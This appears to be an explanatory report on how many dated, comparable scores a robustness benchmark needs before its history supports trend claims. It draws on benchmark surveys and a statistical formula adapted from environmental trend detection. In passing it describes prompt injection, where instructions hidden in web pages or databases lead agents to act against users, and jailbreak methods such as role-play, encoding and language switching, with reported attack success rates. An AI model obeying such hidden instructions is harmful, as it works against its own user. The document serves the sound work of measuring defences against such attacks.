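# How long a benchmark must run before its results support trend analysis

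## What a benchmark's score history can show

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, define it similarly, as a dataset paired with a scoring metric, and note that scores now influence which models people adopt and what research gets done. A robustness benchmark measures how well a model keeps performing when conditions change or someone attacks it.

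Suppose a robustness benchmark came out last year, and this year's models score higher on it than last year's did. To tell whether robustness has improved, one needs the benchmark's score history, meaning the dated scores of different models on that benchmark, and some idea of how much history is enough. There are few conventions to follow. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from January 2026, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

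A score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software and settings an evaluator uses to run the model on the benchmark and score the result. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of AI agents that act in the physical world, measured how often harmful or tampered instructions led the model GPT-6 Astra into an unsafe state. This happened in 72% of runs at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort. The scoring rule also affects results. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, an AI judge counted 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. An evaluator who switched from the judge to the rules between one year and the next could record a four-point improvement with no change in any model. The scores in a usable history must therefore come from the same tasks, attacks, settings and scoring rule.

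### Changed conditions and deliberate attacks

Some robustness tests change the conditions under which a model works. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They degraded ordinary photographs in 15 ways, including blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity, and tested whether image classifiers could still name the object. They did not choose these corruptions to target a particular classifier. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran comparable tests on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They reworded instructions, made tools return errors and changed the tools' data formats.

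Other tests use deliberate attacks. The clearest example today is prompt injection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how an attacker hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them while working for its user then acts against the user's wishes. Evaluators usually report the share of attacks that succeed, so a lower number is better, but some report the share that the model resists.

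Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average performance over a range of disturbances that do not depend on the model, and adversarial robustness as its worst-case performance against small changes that an attacker has tailored to it. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work proving that neural networks can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence called Adversarial Logit Pairing made a classifier much steadier under everyday noise and blur, even though attackers had already beaten the defence. Rising scores on one kind of test are therefore weak evidence of improvement on the other.

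### Six invented scores

A small example makes the terms easier to understand. The benchmark and the scores below are fictitious. A laboratory published the benchmark, a set of prompt-injection attacks, in October 2025 and has run all six models on it with one harness. The example is set in October 2026.

| Model | Release date | Attacks resisted (%) | Best score so far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | 52 | 52 |
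| B | April 2025 | 61 | 61 |
| C | July 2025 | 54 | 61 |
| D | January 2026 | 66 | 66 |
| E | April 2026 | 59 | 66 |
| F | July 2026 | 68 | 68 |

The release dates and their scores make up the score history. The last column is the frontier series, which gives the best score reached by each date. A frontier series cannot fall. If every company released a worse model next year, the column would stay at 68, and a reader who looked only at that column would see a plateau rather than the decline in the typical model's score.

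The trend is the underlying change in scores per year. Climate scientists have worked with short, noisy records for much longer than AI researchers have, and *Trend Analysis*, Shea's guide for users of climate data, treats a trend as generally the same as the slope of a straight line through the points. The best-fitting line through the six invented scores climbs 8 points a year, from 54 in January 2025 to 66 in July 2026. No model is exactly on the line; model B is 5 points above it and model E is 5 points below. Scatter is the standard deviation of the scores around the line, here about 4.7 points (with the usual correction for having fitted the line to the same six scores). Some scatter is measurement error, but much of it can reflect real differences between models, such as when one company trains hard against prompt injection and another releases a small, cheap model.

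With this much scatter, comparing two models can give almost any rate of change. Model D came out six months after model C and scores 12 points higher, which looks like a rate of 24 points a year. Model E came out a year after model B and scores 2 points lower. Both comparisons are accurate, but neither gives a rate close to 8 points a year.

Real pairs of scores have the same weakness. Two scores cannot separate a trend from scatter, however carefully the evaluator measured them. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton publish their results for each model on a dashboard. On a test in which agents handle airline customers' requests, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a robustness score of 0.92, and Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 0.97 for the later model, where 1 means that the disturbances did not reduce the agent's performance.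 The increase may well be progress, but the score matches the plain average of three parts, which changed by very different amounts. Both models scored 1.000 on tool faults. The score rose from 0.894 to 0.919 on altered tool formats and from 0.872 to 1.000 on reworded instructions. By simple arithmetic on the dashboard's figures, rewording accounts for more than four fifths of the gain, and the whole test has 26 tasks.

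A longer record helps, but stretches of it can still mislead. Shea notes that the global temperature record that begins in 1850 shows an undeniable warming trend, yet includes runs of 10 to 15 years in which temperatures fell. He adds that the estimated rate of warming depends on the starting year. Likewise, leaving out model A in the example above lowers the trend from 8 points a year to 6.3.

### Age, span and count

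How long a benchmark has been running can refer to its age, the span of release dates among the models tested on it, or its count of comparable scores. The invented benchmark is 12 months old and has six comparable scores. Its span is 18 months because the laboratory went back and tested models A, B and C, which came out before the benchmark did.

A benchmark's age, the range of release dates its scored models span, and the number of those models don't always increase together. A five-year-old benchmark with scores for only two models has almost no score history. A new benchmark can span three years if its designers also tested older models. The trend line depends on the span and the number of models. Age matters only indirectly, because it gives time for new models to be released and tested.

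Whether a benchmark is old enough for trend analysis can depend on which date is used, as the Princeton work shows. Its method of measuring reliability was new in February 2026, when a preprint covered 14 models and 18 months of releases. A version from a few months later covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, and gives the period of development as 24 months. The tasks come from two existing benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, which other researchers described in 2024, so they are about two years older than the reliability measurements.

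Only comparable scores belong in the count. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, and accuracy rose across the board on the cleaned set. A score on all 50 tasks therefore can't be added directly to a history of scores on the 26. In the invented table, if the laboratory had run model F at a higher reasoning effort than the rest, the count would drop to five and the span to 15 months.

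### Four claims that a history might support

People read quite different things off the same rising line. It helps to keep four claims apart:

1. Scores have risen.
2. Scores rise at a given pace.
3. The pace has changed.
4. Scores will reach a given level by a given date.

The most modest claim is that scores have risen. In the table, this year's three models average 64 and last year's three average 56, but it is unclear whether scatter alone could produce that gap. A claim about how fast scores have risen needs more evidence, because the data must rule out other slopes as well as a flat line. Dropping a single model changes the slope from 8 to 6.3.

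A claim that the pace has changed compares two slopes, each based on only part of the record. In the invented scores, the first three models rise at 4 points a year and so do the last three, but the line through all six rises at 8 because most of the increase falls between July 2025 and January 2026, when no model came out. Developers may have found a better defence that autumn. If the laboratory had also changed its harness then, the jump could be a level shift, a sudden move in the scores caused by a change in the test. Six scores are too few to distinguish these explanations, so a claim of acceleration based on them would be a guess.

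Forecasts are the most sensitive to individual scores. If the line keeps rising at 8 points a year, models will resist 90% of the attacks in July 2029. Without model A, the date moves to the middle of 2030. Both dates assume the line stays straight as it nears 100, which is doubtful once leading models bunch together near the top. The number of scores each claim needs depends on the scatter and on the size of the change to be detected, but a record long enough to show a rise can easily be too short for a forecast.

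More data would not answer one objection to three of the four claims. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lizka (2026) argues that most benchmarks can loosely rank models and mark milestones but do not justify claiming a speed-up or extending a trend line. A typical benchmark combines different kinds of tasks, and the designer's choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. Lizka's example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more of them, its score jumps 20 points, which may mean that mathematical ability is growing faster or that one new skill unlocked 60 similar problems. Lizka makes an exception for scores in natural units, such as the length of task a model can usually complete, measured in human working time.

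Lizka's argument carries over to attacks with little change. If 30 of a benchmark's 100 attacks are versions of one trick, a developer who blocks that trick can gain up to 30 points in a single release. The share of attacks that a model resists would have a natural meaning if the attacks were a fair sample of what the model meets in use, but benchmark designers often don't check this. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, reports that their makers frequently took tasks from existing sources without adjusting them to represent what they wanted to measure. A score history can show that scores on a benchmark rise by 8 points a year, but the claim that models become 8 points more robust each year needs a separate argument about the tasks.

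### Why a higher score need not mean a more robust model

Sometimes the score improves because the model has become better at the task in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this with ImageNet-C. They measured classifiers' errors on degraded photographs relative to those of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier whose score they set at 100. A later classifier, ResNet-50, scored 76.7, a clear improvement. They then measured how much accuracy each classifier lost when the photographs went from clean to degraded, again with AlexNet at 100, and ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on degraded photographs largely because it made fewer mistakes on all photographs. Whether that counts as more robust depends on what the user needs, since it is enough for someone who only wants fewer errors in fog.

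A gain in one setting may also not carry over to another. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in overall reliability on τ-bench but barely any on GAIA across the same set of models. The gap can be far wider for resistance to attacks. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports that none of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded against two leading models working in a web browser. When the same models worked as coding agents in a companion test, hand-written attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time. A score history from the browser test alone would have looked excellent despite this vulnerability. Saban attributes the difference to developers hardening their models for the browser, where attackers concentrate.

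Benchmarks with similar labels don't always agree about which models are better. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning tended to rank the models alike. Agreement among safety benchmarks with the same purpose was often weak, and for some, such as those that test whether models refuse harmful requests, it was frequently near zero or negative. They don't take this as proof that the benchmarks were badly built, since a word like "refusal" may cover several different things. Their groupings also did not include robustness to attack. Still, the weak agreement is a reason to check a second benchmark before treating a rise on one as a rise in the general property.

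Scoring can drift even when the harness stays the same. Many attack benchmarks use an AI judge to decide whether a model's answer was harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels and found that a judge that performs well on one model's answers is less accurate on answers from other models, and that its accuracy also depends on the type of attack. This affects score histories because they cover a sequence of different models. If a laboratory checked its judge against models from 2025, the judge may misclassify answers from 2026 models, and the measured trend would then combine the judge's errors with any real improvement in the models.

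## Why new robustness benchmarks have so few comparable scores

When a research group publishes a benchmark, it tests the models it can get that month, perhaps a dozen. Those scores are enough to rank the models. After that, the score history grows only if someone runs each new model on the same tasks, with the same settings and scoring rule, and publishes the result under the model's name. The benchmark's designers may keep doing this for a year or two. If they stop, the companies that build the models or independent evaluators would need to take over, and they may have other priorities.

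*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, uses a definition in which a community of researchers typically chooses a benchmark "as a shared framework for comparing AI models". A new benchmark has tasks and a scoring rule when it is released, but it becomes a shared framework only if other people adopt it, and they often don't adopt robustness benchmarks.

### What developers report

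Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, has two tables of the benchmark results that developers reported for seven models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large. One table covers nine capability benchmarks, such as GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). The other covers nine benchmarks of responsible AI, which includes safety, fairness, privacy, factual accuracy and robustness. These benchmarks are BBQ, HarmBench, Cybench, SimpleQA, Toxic WildChat, StrongREJECT, WMDP, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay.

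Each table covers seven models and nine benchmarks, which makes 63 possible entries. The capability table has 36 entries filled, and the responsible-AI table has 5. Claude Opus 4.5 accounts for three of those five, two other models have one each, and the remaining four have none.

The entry closest to this subject is StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests when the user attempts a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the model's safeguards. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has a StrongREJECT result. If each of the seven developers released two major models a year and only OpenAI continued to report results, StrongREJECT would gain two developer-reported scores a year instead of a possible 14. A trend in those scores would describe only OpenAI's models.

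The count of 5 in 63 describes responsible-AI reporting in general, because most of the nine benchmarks do not test robustness (BBQ measures social bias and SimpleQA factual accuracy). A tick also means only that a developer reported a result, which may not be comparable with others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently and collates the results, warns that the choices left open at every stage of the process make any two scores hard to compare. A strict count of comparable scores would probably exclude some of the 36 capability results too.

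The AI Index states that the standardized data needed to track progress over time does not exist for "dimensions such as fairness, privacy, and explainability". It does not include robustness among these examples, and elsewhere it treats resistance to jailbreaks as one of the easier properties to standardize. A jailbreak test applies to most chatbots in much the same way, whereas a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for a clinic. Stanford HAI says developers vary widely in whether and how they report jailbreak results. On that account, comparable scores are scarce largely because of inconsistent disclosure, though new attacks also change what a score means over time.

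Stanford HAI notes that developers run internal evaluations and alignment tests and do red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Developers rarely publish results on a common set of benchmarks, so the empty entries do not prove that they neglect robustness. A company that has run the same private attacks on all its models for three years may already have the history of results that outsiders lack, at least for its own products.

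Developers report few scores for most benchmarks, not only those about safety. Researchers found 231 different benchmarks in the public announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of a single developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. In total, 64.5% appeared in three releases or fewer, so each of them gained at most three scores from a year of announcements.

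A few benchmarks were reported much more often. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The 15 most popular benchmarks test mathematics, coding, science, general knowledge, factual accuracy and the ability to follow instructions. None is a robustness benchmark. This is partly because the researchers left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers give more detail on safety and security, so robustness results may be less rare than the announcements suggest. The data also cover only one year, so they cannot show whether reporting is getting better or worse.

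Developers adopt a new benchmark quickly when they want to be compared on it. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions published in 2025, was already the ninth most popular benchmark in that year's announcements, so newness alone does not prevent adoption. Developers are probably slower to adopt robustness benchmarks for commercial reasons. Reporting that one attack in five still succeeds is worse publicity than reporting a record mathematics score, even if that robustness result is the best in the industry.

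Developers may adopt a benchmark quickly but not report scores on it for long. Of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements, 71.9% had come out within the previous three years. Growth in the number of benchmarks explains some of this, but the figure also fits a pattern in which developers switch to newer tests and stop reporting the old ones.

### AILuminate's 39 anonymous systems

If developers don't report comparable scores, an independent body can produce them. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that makes industry-standard benchmarks, is well placed to do this. It launched its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). The working group behind the benchmark included academics from Stanford and Columbia and technical experts from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to hazardous prompts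 in 12 categories, such as violent crime and child exploitation, and MLCommons publishes the grades of named systems.

MLCommons then built a jailbreak test on top of it and released a draft as version 0.5. An evaluator first gives a system plain hazardous prompts and records the share of answers that break no safety rule. The evaluator then disguises the prompts with attack techniques, including role-play, misdirection, encoding and switching between languages, and scores the new answers with the same AI judge. MLCommons calls the difference between the two scores the "Resilience Gap". A system that answers safely 80% of the time normally and 60% under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points.

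The text version used 1,200 prompts to test 39 systems, a large sample for a robustness test. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of the 39 received a lower grade under attack than in normal use. Of those, 29 fell by one grade and six by two. No system scored above "Good", the third of five grades, under attack.

None of these results can go into a score history, because MLCommons replaced the systems' names with labels, from De-Identified System 1 to De-Identified System 39. Without the names, readers can't match the scores to release dates. They can see that jailbreaks worked against almost every system, but not whether the newer systems held up better than the older ones. MLCommons presumably still knows which system is which, and could create 39 dated scores by publishing the names, without running any new tests.

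MLCommons planned to name systems in the next full version, 1.0, which it scheduled for the first quarter of 2026 with public leaderboards and a more accurate judge. In February 2026 it released version 0.7, which contains a classification of attacks and a method for building tests from it, but no new scores. MLCommons (2026) stated that this was "not a Benchmark release". In June 2026 its website still listed the jailbreak benchmark as a version 0.5 draft and cited the original 39 models.

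Many groups test jailbreaks with informal collections of attacks, so two organisations that both report "jailbreak resistance" may have used quite different attacks. The February work addresses this by sorting attacks according to how they manipulate the model and assigning each one to exactly one category. MLCommons also wants attacks written as documented code, so that another group can regenerate the same test later. This should make future score histories more reliable, but it doesn't supply comparable scores for earlier periods.

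Even with names attached, scores from version 0.5 might not fit with those from version 1.0. MLCommons gives the version 0.5 judge a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. Suppose these are the shares of harmful answers that the judge passes and of safe answers that it flags. A system that really answers safely 80% of the time would then receive:

0.80 × 70.3% + 0.20 × 17.1% ≈ 60%

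A perfect judge would score the same answers at 80%. If MLCommons changed judges between versions without correcting for it, the system's score could rise by up to 20 points without any change in its behaviour. To avoid this level shift, MLCommons would have to keep the old answers and rescore them with the new judge.

The errors also make real improvements look smaller. On the same assumptions, a ten-point rise in the true share of safe answers would raise the measured score by only about five points, so a slow trend would be harder to see. MLCommons says the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

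### Which records keep growing

More independent testers began publishing robustness results in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, ran the same tests on four leading models for its first ranking of their safeguards. The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark came out on the same day, 29 July. It grew from a challenge run by the GSMA, a mobile industry association, and Zindi, a data-science platform. It has 4,216 adversarial tests in eight African languages, but the published material includes no model results, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*.

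The company Gray Swan followed later in the year with its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection attackers with up to 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. That gap is large enough to rank the two models clearly, but because these are the tracker's first scores, they can't show whether models in general have become harder to attack.

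The table below compares these benchmarks with two that have longer records, the Princeton reliability tests from Rabanser and colleagues and HELM Safety. HELM Safety is a Stanford suite that combines several safety tests, only some of which involve attacks.

| Benchmark | Who runs it | Launch and latest activity | Named models with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Stanford University | In use by 2025; includes models released from 2023 to 2025 | Nearly 40 |
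| AILuminate jailbreak v0.5 | MLCommons | Draft in 2025; new method, but no new scores, in February 2026 | 0 (39 unnamed) |
| Princeton reliability tests | Rabanser and colleagues | February 2026; extended a few months later | 15 |
| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI | July 2026 | 4 |
| African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark | GSMA and Zindi | July 2026 | 0 |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan | Late 2026 | At least 12 on one of its tests |

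The last column counts models, and how many of their scores are strictly comparable depends on the settings used. For each of the two longest records, one group ran the models itself instead of waiting for developers to report scores. The Princeton group also went back and tested models from 2024.

A benchmark's age explains much less of the shortage. The MLCommons jailbreak test is older than the Princeton tests and covers more than twice as many systems, but its scores can't be used to track change over time because MLCommons doesn't name the systems. If it did, the test would have one of the larger records in the table.

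Another advantage of tests that anyone can repeat is that their score histories do not depend on one organisation. For example, anyone with a classifier and the photographs from ImageNet-C, the 2019 test of image classifiers on degraded photographs, can add a score years later, because the photographs stay the same, each has a correct label, and no AI judge is involved. For the same reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich could include AlexNet, which was then seven years old.

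Jailbreak tests are harder to repeat, partly because their designers often keep the attacks secret. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts to prevent misuse. Secrecy also stops developers from training their models on the test, which would raise scores without making the models safer in general. However, it means that only the test's owner can add new scores. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, released 500 of the more than 1,010 adversarial prompts in *Fortress*, its test of safeguards against national-security risks, and kept the rest private. Outsiders can run the public prompts, but they cannot reproduce the leaderboard, which also uses the private ones.

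Access to the models is another obstacle. If an outside group sends thousands of harmful prompts through a company's ordinary interface, the company's abuse detection may block it as a suspected attacker. MLCommons avoids this through agreements in which providers authorise its tests, and it says that no academic benchmark has such arrangements. MLCommons is making the case for its own role here, but the difficulty is plausible, and a maths benchmark does not face it. A university group might manage one round of testing for a paper and then struggle to repeat it for every new model.

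When only one organisation can add scores, the history ends if that organisation stops. Scale AI also ran a leaderboard based on 1,000 human-written prompts designed to draw harmful answers from models. Its *Adversarial Robustness* page gives the aim as measuring "the community's progress" in steering models away from harmful output, which a score history could show. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025. Fortress cannot simply continue the record, because its prompts and scoring method are different. The old leaderboard ranked models by their number of serious violations, whereas Fortress uses a panel of AI judges with a separate marking guide for each prompt.

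Some benchmark owners do plan for the long term. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework that rates benchmarks on how well they guard against 57 kinds of failure. The median longevity score among 26 benchmarks was 5 out of 100, while the main AILuminate benchmark scored 75. MLCommons built AILuminate with reserve prompts and intends to replace prompts that no longer separate good systems from bad ones. This keeps the test useful, but each replacement changes the tasks and makes old and new scores harder to compare. A high longevity rating also doesn't mean that an organisation's other benchmarks have comparable scores, and MLCommons' jailbreak test still has no scores for named systems.

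Developers could also agree on a common scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has proposed one for jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the draft rates a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to find and use. The scale would help companies decide which weaknesses to fix first, but it rates individual jailbreaks, not models. The ratings also depend on what attackers can already do. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, and those tools will improve, so a zero in 2026 will probably not mean the same as a zero in 2028. To compare the two years, someone would have to rate the 2026 jailbreaks again by 2028 standards.

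## Calculating how much data a trend needs

Whether the 15 models in the Princeton reliability tests are enough to show a trend depends on how much the scores scatter, how fast they change and how the release dates are spread. Environmental scientists face a similar problem when they ask how long a station must measure ozone before a slow change stands out from ordinary variation. Their formula also works for benchmarks, with one change.

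### A formula for monthly measurements

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give the number of years of monthly data that a researcher needs to detect a straight-line trend. The result builds on work that Tiao and colleagues published in 1990:

years = [3.3 × (scatter ÷ trend per year) × √((1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

The trend is the one the researcher hopes to detect, in the same units as the scatter. φ (phi) is the autocorrelation, the tendency of successive measurements to fall on the same side of the trend line. Daily temperatures are strongly autocorrelated because an unusually warm day often follows another warm day. If each measurement is independent of the last, φ is 0 and the square root equals 1.

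The number 3.3 comes from the usual test for a trend, which requires the estimated slope to be at least twice its standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate). If there is no trend, an estimate passes this test by chance about 5% of the time. If the true slope is exactly twice the standard error, the estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, so the researcher misses the trend half the time. When the researcher does detect it, the estimate is too high, because only estimates above the true slope pass. Weatherhead and colleagues wanted a 90% chance of detecting a trend, which requires the true slope to be 1.3 standard errors above the threshold, or 3.3 in total.

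The exponent is 2/3 because the precision of the estimated slope grows with the length of the record to the power 3/2. Doubling the length doubles the number of measurements and spreads them over twice the time, which together make the estimate about 2.8 times (2 to the power 3/2) as precise. Solving for the number of years inverts the exponent to 2/3.

Detecting a slow environmental change often takes decades of data. If a measurement varies by 10% from month to month and its trend is 5% a decade, Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that a researcher needs 16.3 years of data when the autocorrelation φ is 0, and 23.4 years when φ is 0.5. In the second case, a researcher who ignored the autocorrelation would underestimate the time needed by about seven years.

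A later check supports the method, though it is less accurate when autocorrelation is strong. *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* (2016) recalculated the 1990 results for a closely related model, in which a trend begins at a known date. The required record lengths agreed reasonably well. The standard errors differed by up to 17% when φ was 0.8, and by less in longer records.

### From months to models

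A benchmark gains a score when someone tests a new model, which doesn't happen every month, so the formula needs a term, k, for the number of comparable models a year. The version below was adapted for AI benchmarks for this report and is not a published result. It assumes that release dates are evenly spaced and that φ is 0.

It starts from the standard error of a regression slope:

standard error = scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the dates from their average)

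Over n years there are k × n models. When dates are spread evenly over n years, their average squared distance from the middle is about n²/12. The sum is therefore k × n × n²/12, or kn³/12, which gives:

standard error ≈ scatter × √(12 ÷ (k × n³))

The n³ contains both effects of a longer record, since one n comes from the extra models and n² from the wider spread of dates. Setting the trend equal to 3.3 standard errors and solving for n gives:

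years = [3.3 × √(12/k) × scatter ÷ trend]^(2/3)

With 12 models a year, √(12/k) equals 1 and the formula is the same as the one for monthly data. The approximation is also close to the exact value in small samples. For eight models at four a year, with a scatter of 5 points, it gives a standard error of 3.06 points a year, compared with 3.09 from the exact expression in the appendix to Weatherhead and colleagues' article, converted from monthly to quarterly data.

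Take a robustness benchmark scored from 0 to 100, with a scatter of 5 points. If scores improve by 10 points a year and 12 comparable models come out each year, the calculation is:

[3.3 × 1 × 5/10]^(2/3) = 1.65^(2/3) ≈ 1.4 years

With four models tested a year, √(12/4) is about 1.73, and the required time rises to 2.0 years. If the trend is only 3 points a year, the required time at the same testing rate is 4.5 years. The table shows these and other results from the adapted formula, with the number of models tested by then in brackets.

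| True trend | 12 models a year | 4 models a year | 2 models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 1.4 years (17) | 2.0 years (8) | 2.5 years (5) |
| 5 points a year | 2.2 years (27) | 3.2 years (13) | 4.0 years (8) |
| 3 points a year | 3.1 years (37) | 4.5 years (18) | 5.7 years (11) |

Testing more models a year shortens the wait, but not by much. Going from four models a year to 12 triples the work and cuts the wait by about 30%, while halving the scatter cuts it by 37%. Slower schedules also need fewer models in total, because their dates are further apart. The smallest counts in the table are too low, because the formula is inaccurate with only a handful of points.

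Autocorrelation lengthens the wait here too. If the autocorrelation between successive scores (φ) is 0.5, the wait with 12 models a year rises from 1.4 to 2.0 years. The table in Weatherhead and colleagues' article gives the same two figures for this ratio of scatter to trend.

When the scores already exist, it is more useful to turn the formula around and ask what trend they could reveal:

smallest detectable trend = 3.3 × √(12/k) × scatter ÷ n^(3/2)

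Rabanser and colleagues' 15 models cover about two years, or 7.5 models a year. If the scatter on one of their measures were 5 points out of 100, the researchers would have a 90% chance of detecting a trend of about 7.4 points a year. They would often miss a trend of 3 points a year, so finding no significant change would not show that the models had stopped improving.

### What the scatter consists of

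The worked example used an assumed scatter of 5 points. In practice, scatter has several causes, and a benchmark's designers can reduce only some of them.

Scores vary partly because a benchmark has a limited number of questions. Suppose a model would resist half of all attacks of a certain kind. On a benchmark with 200 such attacks, its score will vary around 50% with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 points, depending partly on which attacks the designers included. With 1,000 attacks, the standard error is 1.6 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 4 points, and two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in a simple comparison.

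On a fixed benchmark, the two models face the same questions, but a simple comparison treats them as if they had faced different ones. If the designers happened to choose easy attacks, every model scores too high, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. Wang compared many pairs of models on many tests and found that the error in the difference between two scores was usually about as large as the error in one score. If the errors were independent, it would be 1.4 times as large. This suggests that the two models share about half of their error variance. If so, 200 questions add about 2.5 points to the scatter around a trend line, rather than 3.5. Resistance to attack may not follow the same pattern, since two models with similar overall scores can have different weaknesses.

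Scores also vary because the same model gives different answers on different runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this for agents that fix software faults, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools, and ran each setup ten times. The best and worst runs of a single setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviations were mostly between 1 and 2 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation. They warn that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be only a lucky run.

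An evaluator can reduce the error from randomness in a model's answers by running the model several times and averaging the scores. Adding this error to the 3.5 points above would count it twice. When an evaluator runs a model once on each question and marks each answer right or wrong, the simple formula already covers both the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers.

The remaining scatter comes from real differences between models, so adding questions or runs will not reduce it. It is probably the largest part of the scatter on many benchmarks. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents speed up existing programs, reports three full runs for each of eight models. The standard deviation between runs of the same model was 0.6 to 3.9 points. The models' average scores ranged from 11.8 to 35.8, and the standard deviation of those averages is about 7.5 points. Some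 of this variation is progress rather than scatter, because the group includes older and newer versions of the same models. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 20.7 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 29.7.

The sources of scatter combine by their squares, so reducing a small one barely changes the total. A scatter of 5 points has a variance of 25, and question sampling would account for at most about half of that, if it contributed its full 3.5 points. In that case, writing 800 new attacks to expand the benchmark from 200 questions to 1,000 would reduce the scatter from 5 points to 3.9. For a trend of 10 points a year at four models a year, the wait would fall only from 2.0 years to 1.7.

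A standard deviation of 5 points may be far too low for tests of deliberate attack. Two of the models in Gray Swan's first results were 92 points apart. One gap is not enough to estimate a standard deviation, but 20 points would not be surprising. With that standard deviation and four models a year, a trend of 10 points a year would take about 5.1 years to detect.

An analyst could reduce the real differences between models by including only similar ones, such as each developer's flagship. This would shorten the wait, but the trend would apply only to models of that kind. A company that uses a cheaper model would learn little from it.

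### Where the formula is too optimistic

The threshold of two standard errors suits a long record. In a short record, the estimate of scatter is rough, and the points may lie unusually close to a line by chance. The usual remedy is Student's t-test, which Shea also describes for climate data. It sets a higher threshold when there are fewer points. FLHealthCHARTS, the Florida health department's statistics website, uses the test for yearly disease rates, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of years minus two. By the same rule, eight models give six degrees of freedom, so the slope must be at least 2.45 times its standard error. With six models, it must be at least 2.78 times.

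The six invented scores from the start of this account have a slope of 8 points a year, with a standard error of about 3.6. The ratio of the two is 2.2, which passes the two-standard-error rule but fails the t-test. The adapted formula also suggests that six models are too few. With a scatter of 4.7 points and four models a year, detecting a trend of 8 points a year takes nine models, or about two and a quarter years.

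The stricter test also changes the worked example. With eight models over two years, it would detect a trend of 10 points a year about 75% of the time, rather than 90%. Adding a ninth model brings the chance back to about 90%. The correction is larger for the table's smallest entry, five models over 2.5 years, so that entry should not be treated as a safe minimum.

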